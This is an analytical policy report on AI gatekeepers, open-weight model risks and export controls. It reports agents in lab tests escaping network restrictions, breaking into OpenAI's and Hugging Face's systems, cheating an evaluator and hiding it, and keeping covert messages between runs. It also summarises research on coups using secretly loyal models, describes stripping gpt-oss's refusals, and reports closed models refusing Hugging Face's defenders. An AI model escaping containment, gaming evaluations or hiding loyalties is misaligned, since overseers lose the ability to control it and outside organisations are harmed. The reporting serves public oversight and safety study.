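The figure most often cited for this story comes from the marketplace OpenRouter, where the combined usage share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. DeepSeek's open models led by a clear margin.

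The government can't have caused most of that fall. The directive came on 12 June, more than five months into the period. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so it had little usage to lose, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. GPT-5.6 had no public users when OpenAI agreed to limit it. The restrictions could have frightened customers away from closed models in general, but only in the last weeks of the period, when the decline was probably already well under way.

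Price better explains much of the fall in closed developers' share on OpenRouter, since closed models had been getting more expensive. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 at about this time, and it came close to the leading American models on several benchmarks. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Weekly figures from just before 12 June to a few weeks after 1 July would better separate the effect of the restrictions from these other factors. A sharp drop in the closed developers' share around 12 June and a recovery after 1 July would mean that the restrictions mattered briefly, while a steady fall throughout would mean that they hardly mattered.

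Foreign governments may react more slowly and for longer. The directive treated British and Canadian users like Chinese ones, even though a British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. RUSI argues that losing a model overnight makes other countries more eager to develop their own or to build on open weights, often Chinese ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The American gatekeeper looks especially hard to trust from abroad, because foreign users can't vote in American elections and have little chance of challenging an export order.

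### What went wrong inside the laboratories

Closed developers say they can protect the public because they keep control of their models. In the summer of 2026, several of them lost some of that control during their own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest incident and Anthropic's first disclosures, and Nolan and MeriTalk report the others.

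| Who was testing | What happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Agents evaded network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | An audit in July |
| Anthropic | In four incidents, models reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems | A search of about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, May to August | Agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department | The New York Times reported it |
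| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes | Meta disclosed it in August |
| AISI, July | Two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | AISI disclosed it |

These incidents weren't equally serious. Meta's and Anthropic's break-ins followed from mistakes that left test systems connected to the internet, and AISI had chosen to give its models internet access. Without a human directing the individual steps, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that were supposed to contain them, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

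OpenAI has some of the best security staff in the industry. Its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand until July what the company's own agents were doing. At one stage the company rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It found four incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, a million test runs would produce about 28. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, where models aren't working on hacking exercises, but it could also be higher if the search missed some incidents. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or it may not have searched its records.

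The incidents undermine the claim that a capable model is safe as long as its developer keeps the weights. But they are consistent with the narrower claim that a developer can intervene when something goes wrong, since OpenAI could halt its tests, study the logs and repair its systems. A panel of scientists that advises the United Nations warned that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

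AISI's experience shows that moving models from companies to governments wouldn't solve the problem either. Its models went after real targets during a test supervised by staff who specialise in dangerous AI. AISI says it is adding network controls and real-time monitoring.

### How a small group could use controlled AI to seize power

These accidents happen when holders lose control of their models. A gatekeeper that kept perfect control could still be dangerous if it used the models to take power.

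*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government or stay in office illegally has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process orders, and engineers have to keep systems running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need these people's cooperation.

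The report describes three ways this could happen.

- A head of state or company chief replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, such as military robots that obey one commander whatever the law requires.
- Someone involved in training a model gives it a secret loyalty. The model appears to serve everybody until the moment comes, by which time the army or the civil service depends on it.
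- A few people get exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan, to hack, or to design weapons that their opponents can't match.

The fewer helpers a plot needs, the fewer chances there are for someone to object. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is less than 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully, so the actual chances would differ.

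This creates a problem for advocates of restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues want to give fewer employees access to model weights, so that fewer can steal or leak them. But fewer employees could then notice if a model had acquired a hidden loyalty, or if executives were using it for something illegal. The unpublished White House framework has a milder version of this problem, if the reports are right. For up to 30 days, government reviewers would have access to a new frontier model while most employees of the company that built it did not. A month of supervised testing is far from a coup, but it would be wise to have someone outside the administration read those detailed access logs.

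The argument's weakest point is its assumption about what AI can do. Today's models can't replace an army or run a ministry, and armed forces would have to buy and trust many autonomous systems before one person could command the forces alone. Courts, journalists and rival agencies would have years to object. Davidson and colleagues can reply that the time to write rules is before the systems exist, because a leader who already has a loyal robot army has no reason to accept any.

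The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a small example of how a private company can restrain a government. Anthropic objected to some military and surveillance uses of its models, and it could do so because it controlled them. But Anthropic lost its standing with the Pentagon over the dispute, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work soon after, according to the Center for American Progress. A company's refusal therefore protects the public only if its competitors also refuse.

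Open weights help with some of these dangers more than others. A group can't have exclusive use of a capability that everyone can download, and open models that trail by a few months limit how far ahead any group can get. That protection is weaker than the lag suggests, because a government with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies. Publishing weights might also help outsiders look for secret loyalties in a model, although the version inside a weapons system could differ from the public one. Open weights do nothing about robots that openly obey an individual. Only rules about what the armed forces may buy and whom their systems must obey would address that.

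Davidson and colleagues recommend such rules, together with audits for hidden loyalties, more openness about what companies' most advanced systems can do, and sharing those capabilities among several independent institutions.

### Checks on the gatekeepers

The existing arrangements differ most in whether anyone outside can see the criteria or challenge a decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | What a developer can do about it |
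|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive of June 2026 | Commerce Department | No | Argue with the department, with little recourse in court |
| Framework of August 2026 | NSA director designates models; several agencies review them | No | Decline to take part, and risk the consequences |
| Accord of September 2026 | Each company, with its own auditor and board committee | The accord is public, but each company's internal standards are still to come | Nothing to challenge, since nobody outside can stop a model |
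| EU AI Act | European Commission | Largely, in the law and its guidelines | Go to the Court of Justice |

RUSI calls the contrast with the EU, where a published law defines the regulator's power to test models, "arguably the heart of the matter". A government that needs to keep its test questions secret can still publish what kind of harm it is testing for, how severe the harm must be, who decides, and how many models it has reviewed and delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a good principle: officials may classify the contents of a decision but never its existence.

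Shared criteria would also protect developers from pressure. Without them, as RUSI points out, each company negotiates its terms with the government alone, and a company that has just had a dispute with the Pentagon has little leverage. Developers also have a commercial reason to please officials, since being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts.

**Court review.** Anthropic said during the dispute that it supports a government power to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive impose temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, the government could still have suspended Fable on the evening of 12 June, but it would then have had to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary.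 Anthropic could have shown the judge that other models found the same flaws. A congressional override would have been too slow to help, since the dispute lasted less than three weeks.

Courts could not have helped OpenAI's customers when GPT-5.6 was delayed. A judge can review a government order, but OpenAI delayed the model because of a request it chose to accept. The more the government relies on such requests, the fewer of its decisions anyone can appeal. A law could address this by requiring officials to put any request to delay or limit a model in writing and publish it within a few days. The request would lapse unless officials followed it with a formal order.

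Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, so Bullock's worry about lenient evaluators applies here too. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor whom the company does not pay or command and who can stop a system as well as criticise it. The Associated Press reports that Nat Purser's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

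Evaluators also need enough access to find problems. RUSI found no agreement on how much is adequate, and says laboratories hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator. Wider access also creates security risks. Both Meta's incident and Anthropic's break-ins began in test environments that a third party ran, and Irregular, the company involved in Meta's case, blamed the same type of misconfiguration for both. Anyone licensing outside evaluators should therefore inspect their security as strictly as a developer's.

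Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for whether a promise of oversight has substance. The company should name the person who can stop a system, say when the arrangement took effect, give a number that others can verify, and show that somebody has used or tested the stop. By that standard, the accord so far supplies only dates. The June directive did better in one respect because it showed that the government can stop a frontier model, though it also showed that one department can do so without publishing its reasons.

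The test requires very little of a company, so its proposers think one laboratory could go first without waiting for its rivals. This also limits the test, because a company could publish the name of an executive who has the authority to stop a system but strong financial reasons not to. The proposers acknowledge this by treating publication as a first step, to be followed by contracts that give an outsider the power to stop a system, and later by law.

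While Fable was offline, customers could still use models from OpenAI and Google, so having several developers protected them against the loss of one model. It offered much less protection against the government, because all three companies are American and OpenAI accepted a delay within two weeks of seeing Anthropic lose its models. Having frontier models held in different countries protects users against a government better than adding more holders in the same country.

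Downloaded copies of a Chinese open model are the clearest example of AI that Washington can't order shut down, and they kept working throughout June. But users depend on Chinese developers to publish the next version, and those developers answer to the Chinese government, which has its own reasons for wanting control. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If he is right, open weights will stop being an alternative to the gatekeepers at about the level of capability where people would most want one.

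## How much open release adds to harm and to defence

Publishing a model's weights gives them to attackers and defenders alike. A model that can find a security flaw in a company's network is useful to both a thief and the company's engineers. Whether a release does harm therefore depends on how much each side gains over what it could already do.

### The marginal-risk method

The usual measure of harm from an open release is its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to the danger that exists anyway. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other institutions developed this measure in a policy brief in December 2023 and a longer paper in early 2024. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief proposes two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technology. An open model that provides facts about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the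 same facts.

The longer paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divides the analysis into six steps.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large that threat is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
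5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper finds that in early 2024 open models added little to the risk of hackers finding software flaws, because hackers had used automated tools to search for them for years and defenders could run the same tools first. It finds a considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill produce them in large numbers, and anyone could get around the models' safeguards.

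The paper also reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six left part of the analysis incomplete. It concludes that those studies didn't show an added risk on their own, not that they were wrong. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. When the evidence is thin, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the method doesn't settle. Defenders of openness want proof of added risk before a restriction, while advocates of restriction want proof of safety before a release, since nobody can reverse it.

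The method's designers acknowledge other limits. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out AI takeover scenarios, which it calls speculative.

### The American government's advice in 2024

The US government took up the method in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had asked for the report in his 2023 executive order on AI. After reading 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence didn't show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

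NTIA advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. Officials would gather evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if a model crossed one. They would watch the leading closed models for early warning, since similar abilities would probably reach open models within months or years. NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model.

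That advice was reasonable in 2024, when the agency could write that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. Developers are much less sure now. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University.

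President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but part of the monitoring plan survived. CAISI now tests leading open models, often within weeks of their release, but a bad result isn't linked to any decision. The Tsinghua project notes that government bodies have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available but have not created a clear mechanism for doing it.

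### A baseline that moves

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risk from weights already released. This test is sensible for a single decision. For example, once Kimi K3 was available to everyone, blocking a slightly weaker American model would have protected hardly anyone.

This reasoning causes trouble when every developer follows it, as Tse and colleagues also recognise. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some scale of dangerous ability, society can tolerate 60, and each new release adds 4 points. After six releases the best open model scores 64, although no single release added much. If the test has a margin of error of 5 points, nobody could even show that any one developer had added anything.

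The order of release also affects how much risk each model adds. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, the first to publish adds nearly all the risk. Each therefore has an excuse to publish if it expects the other to do so anyway.

The advance from one open model to the next can look small. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Eight months later Moonshot released K3, which competed with the best American models.

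A regulator can avoid the problem by asking both how much a model adds to what people can already download and whether its abilities are tolerable in themselves. NTIA hinted at the second question when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. If a model adds little but its abilities are intolerable, blocking it may achieve little by itself, but the government would still learn that it needs better defences against the models already in circulation.

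### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI applied the method to its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether someone could retrain the model until it reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

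*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left the model about as capable as before. They then trained one version to do better at biology with a web browser and another to do better at hacking.

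They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained model beat o3 by about a point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

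The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. No version did better than o3, and in simulated networks every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models but didn't significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test design is fairly reassuring. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for the comparison but not the rival models. The tests therefore understate what an attacker could do with the rival models, so they probably overstate how much risk gpt-oss added.

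The tests have two larger weaknesses. Most are written questions that stand in for real laboratory work, and good answers don't give someone laboratory skill. They also measure a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and they warned that a series of releases could get there without any single large step.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

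Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since run a randomised trial of how well AI helps people do the physical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had little laboratory experience, and assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

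Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
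|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice had no easy way to notice.

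The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

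The participants used closed models with the safety classifiers switched off, which is fairly close to using an open model without safeguards. The strongest general model they had was probably GPT-5, which was available only for the last two weeks. By the spring of 2026, open models had reached about the same general level on Epoch AI's index. The trial is therefore relevant to those models if their knowledge of biology has kept pace with their general ability. It can't show what a novice could do with Kimi K3 or anything later.

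The study by Hong and colleagues also can't show how well a determined attacker would do. The laboratory was already equipped, which made the task easier than it would be in reality, and participants did the steps separately without having to join them into one project. But an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, some training in biology, or more practice at getting useful answers from AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

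### Hacking tests in 2026

The evidence on hacking is newer because testers can run the exercises on a computer in days. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 could therefore do roughly what Anthropic's customers could do in February, but without a company monitoring their use.

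That July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage, says K3 scored 32.2% on 41 tasks in which a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. The top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the leading American models did on 20 tasks.

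K3 did better in the simulated corporate network where GLM-5.2 had fallen behind. It reportedly completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. According to TechInformed, the institutes also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack systems.

How dangerous K3 is depends on what it is compared with. It is well behind the best closed models, but a criminal can't easily get those models to help. It is a real advance on earlier open models. The most likely victims are small organisations with weak defences, because K3 completed the full attack in only one of ten attempts, on a simulated network that nobody was defending. In OpenAI's tests a year earlier, no model had scored above zero on the company's simulated networks without hints. The networks were different,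 so this is only a rough sign of how much had changed.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Independent testers have quickly removed the safeguards from published models. Safeguards can also fail by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because it leaves no hidden ability for an attacker to uncover. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and others, argues that such filtering gives open models safeguards that resist tampering. The paper used models with about 7 billion parameters, one four-hundredth the size of K3.

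OpenAI mildly filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biological datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data it had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests after OpenAI trained both to stop refusing.

Halving some of the data achieved little here, but stricter filtering might still work. A model trained on half the textbooks on a subject may still learn most of what they contain. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker who restored the missing biology data might not gain much either, which would be reassuring. They say the opposite is also possible, and they didn't test which is true.

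Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good model for most customers. Hacking relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a model that didn't understand how software breaks would also be bad at fixing it. Since users can supply the missing papers later, filtering is most useful against people who don't know what to look for.

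### What defenders gain

The best recent example for supporters of open release comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators asked leading American closed models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused. ComplexDiscovery reports that the models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open model to help contain the intrusion.

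Such refusals are hard to avoid, because records of a break-in contain the attacker's commands and code. Perversely, the attacking agents had fewer restrictions than the people trying to stop them, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test.

The example is limited evidence because it comes from Hugging Face's own account, and the company's business is hosting open models. Nobody has shown how much the Chinese model contributed or how the response would have gone without it. The investigators lacked a model that would read the data, and they may not have needed a very capable one. The case is therefore a stronger argument for keeping good open models available than for publishing every new frontier model.

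#### Whether trusted access would be enough

A closed developer could meet the same need by giving verified defenders an account with fewer refusals. Anthropic already does something like this for organisations with early access to Mythos. Such access is better than an open model for finding flaws before attackers do, because defenders get the strongest system available.

Access that requires approval is less suitable for an emergency, because a company under attack can't wait a week and would have to enrol beforehand. Hugging Face would presumably qualify, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software might never apply. Defenders may also be unwilling to send an outside company records that include passwords and customer data. When Hugging Face was attacked, one possible supplier of help was OpenAI, whose agents were carrying out the attack. Users can also lose access,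 as Mythos users did in June.

Large organisations could therefore use trusted access for most of their work and keep an open model on their own machines as a backup. Smaller ones would need a security company to do this for them, or a much simpler way to enrol in trusted access.

#### Attackers and defenders in hacking

One example of successful defence doesn't show which side gains more overall. The Stanford and Princeton researchers expected AI to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can scan them for signs of attack at machine speed. They assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would spend money on using them. The Tsinghua project's assessment is more pessimistic, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to protect against all of them, and because AI is still too unreliable for defenders to trust it fully in the systems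 that attackers most want to reach. The project cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

Both can be right about different defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast frequently updated software with water systems, and a tool that finds flaws helps defenders only if they can install the fixes.

#### Attackers and defenders in biology

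The case for defence is weaker in biology, where Amodei, like Hendrycks and his colleagues, fears that attackers have the advantage. Amodei argues in his statement for Anthropic that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. A better model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

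The first half of this argument requires that Amodei's attacker be able to make the virus. In the novice trial, the leading models of 2025 didn't measurably increase the share of novices who could complete even a simplified version of the work. NTIA had similarly said the year before that information may not be the main barrier to making such weapons. But this evidence concerns only whether the danger has arrived, and defence would be no faster if it did.

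Defenders also need open weights less in biology. Vaccine researchers work in institutions that a developer can vet, and they seldom need an answer within the hour. Closed models might refuse some of their legitimate questions, as they refused Hugging Face's, but trusted access could solve most of that problem. If an open model substantially helps attackers in this field, it is unlikely to help defenders enough to make up for it.

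### What is known about hacking, biology and loss of control

Loss of control has the least evidence of the three. OpenAI left self-improvement out of its worst-case tests because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold for it. The joint British and American assessment of K3 concerned hacking. An open model that can attack a network without help has one of the skills it would need to spread by itself, but not necessarily the others.

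| | Measured | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | What open models can do in exercises and undefended simulated networks | Poorly defended organisations are in more danger | How many real attacks open models have enabled or helped to stop |
| **Biology** | Answers to written tests, and novices' laboratory work with closed models from mid-2025 | Newer open models help more, because they are more capable | Whether a novice with one of them could make a dangerous pathogen |
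| **Loss of control** | Some of the skills involved, such as attacking networks | Nobody could shut down every copy of an open model | How likely such a model is to spread, and how far it would get |

The unknowns about hacking should be the easiest to reduce, because attacks happen every day. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, whether it was open or closed, and whether the victim used a model to respond. If governments collected such reports for a year, they would have a much better idea of how much open release helps attackers and defenders. They can't learn about biology or loss of control this way without waiting for a disaster. In those fields they will have to rely on trials and controlled tests, and decide how much risk to accept before they have the results.

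## Whether a limit on release can be enforced

Suppose a government sets a limit on risk, and testers find an open-weight model that exceeds it. If the developer is American, the US government can pass a law against publication and fine a company that disobeys. But the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are Chinese, and the US can't stop them from publishing. The European Union can't either, though it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

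Even if a government can't contain published weights, it can act on the chips used to train a model, on any use of an American model's answers in training, and on the hosts from which most people who want to use a large model will rent it. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the usual argument that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would bind only legitimate companies and researchers. He is right about the weights, but his argument doesn't apply to controls on training or hosting.

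### How much Americans use Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and published their report on 20 November. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track.

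Their best-known figure, reported in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), is that 60% of American token requests on the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's paper, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) and Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) give other figures from OpenRouter, but the figures don't all measure the same thing.

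| Period | Share of OpenRouter tokens | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Chinese open-weight models, all users | Manhattan Institute |
| Peaks in 2025 | Nearly 30% | Chinese open-weight models, all users | Manhattan Institute |
| April 2026 | Over 45% | Models from Chinese developers, all users | Manhattan Institute |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% | Chinese models, US companies | eWeek |
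| August 2026 | 60% | Open-weight models from any country, American requests | Uren |
| Week of 14 September 2026 | 57–67% | Chinese models, businesses in several regions | Exame |

The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company can run open weights on its own machines without sending traffic through OpenRouter. The data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which biases them toward overstating the Chinese share.

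Chinese models' share of tokens can be much larger than their share of spending. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If 60% of tokens went to models at one-thirtieth of the price, those models would earn less than 5% of the spending. The use of Chinese models has still grown remarkably, so any rule against using them would now disrupt many ordinary businesses.

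The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think a model is harder to trace than a radio, since someone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. But a model can be easier to replace. A company that uses one through a marketplace can switch in an afternoon, though a company that has retrained it on its own data might need months.

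### Before and after publication

The US government has mostly used export controls to influence foreign developers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Before publication, the US government can require a licence to send an American model's weights abroad. It can't do this to a Chinese developer's weights, but it can restrict what the developer needs from American companies, such as chips and access to closed models. After publication, licensing the weights is pointless, and American export rules generally don't cover published information. The government can still control the equipment people need to run the model and the companies that run it for them.

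An order against publishing or hosting weights in the United States could also be challenged under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way. Chip controls avoid this problem, which is one reason to start with them.

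### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Chip controls work on companies that the United States and its allies can punish, including Nvidia, AMD, the manufacturer TSMC, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They don't stop China from using chips already in the country, making chips with its factories' existing equipment, or getting chips through intermediaries.

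Some of the potential supply is legal. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If Alibaba's chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would have been enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

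Smuggling matters because a good open model needs far fewer chips than that. At the rate used earlier for H100s, the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,900 chips three months. Experiments and failed runs would add to that, but an intermediary who can divert a few thousand chips can supply most of what such a model requires, even if the controls stop the other hundred thousand.

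Enforcement has been slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which stops American exporters from supplying them without a licence, until 23 November 2026. In June, the former White House official Chris McGuire discussed two further gaps on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials had just closed one, for overseas subsidiaries, with an emergency fix on a Sunday. The other, for foundries that make chips to other companies' designs, was still open.

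Congress may tighten the controls in its annual defence bill. As of 1 December, lawmakers were considering language from four bills: the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts. Under the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. House leaders of both parties support including chip restrictions, so some version has a good chance of passing, although the final text could be weaker.

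### Rented compute abroad

For years, rules written for physical shipments left a large gap because a Chinese developer could rent chips in Thailand or Malaysia without importing anything. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to close that gap.

The rule can influence foreign data-centre companies because they want to keep buying American chips. It is less likely to catch a developer that rents through a front company, since the data-centre operator may not know who the real customer is. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That helps against smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Enforcing the rule would require operators to identify their customers' real owners and investigate any order large enough for serious training.

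### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The closed model's owner can look for such accounts and ban them, and the government can punish the companies behind them. Neither can do much about answers that customers have posted online, or about a developer that buys answers someone else collected.

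Proving distillation is also difficult. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the Select Committee that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is suggestive, but a model can also learn to do this from the many ChatGPT answers on ordinary web pages. The committee had separately concluded in 2025 that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to make R1.

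Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the main test case for enforcement after Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5 and using restricted chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Moonshot denies distilling Fable 5, and the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's remarks unfounded.

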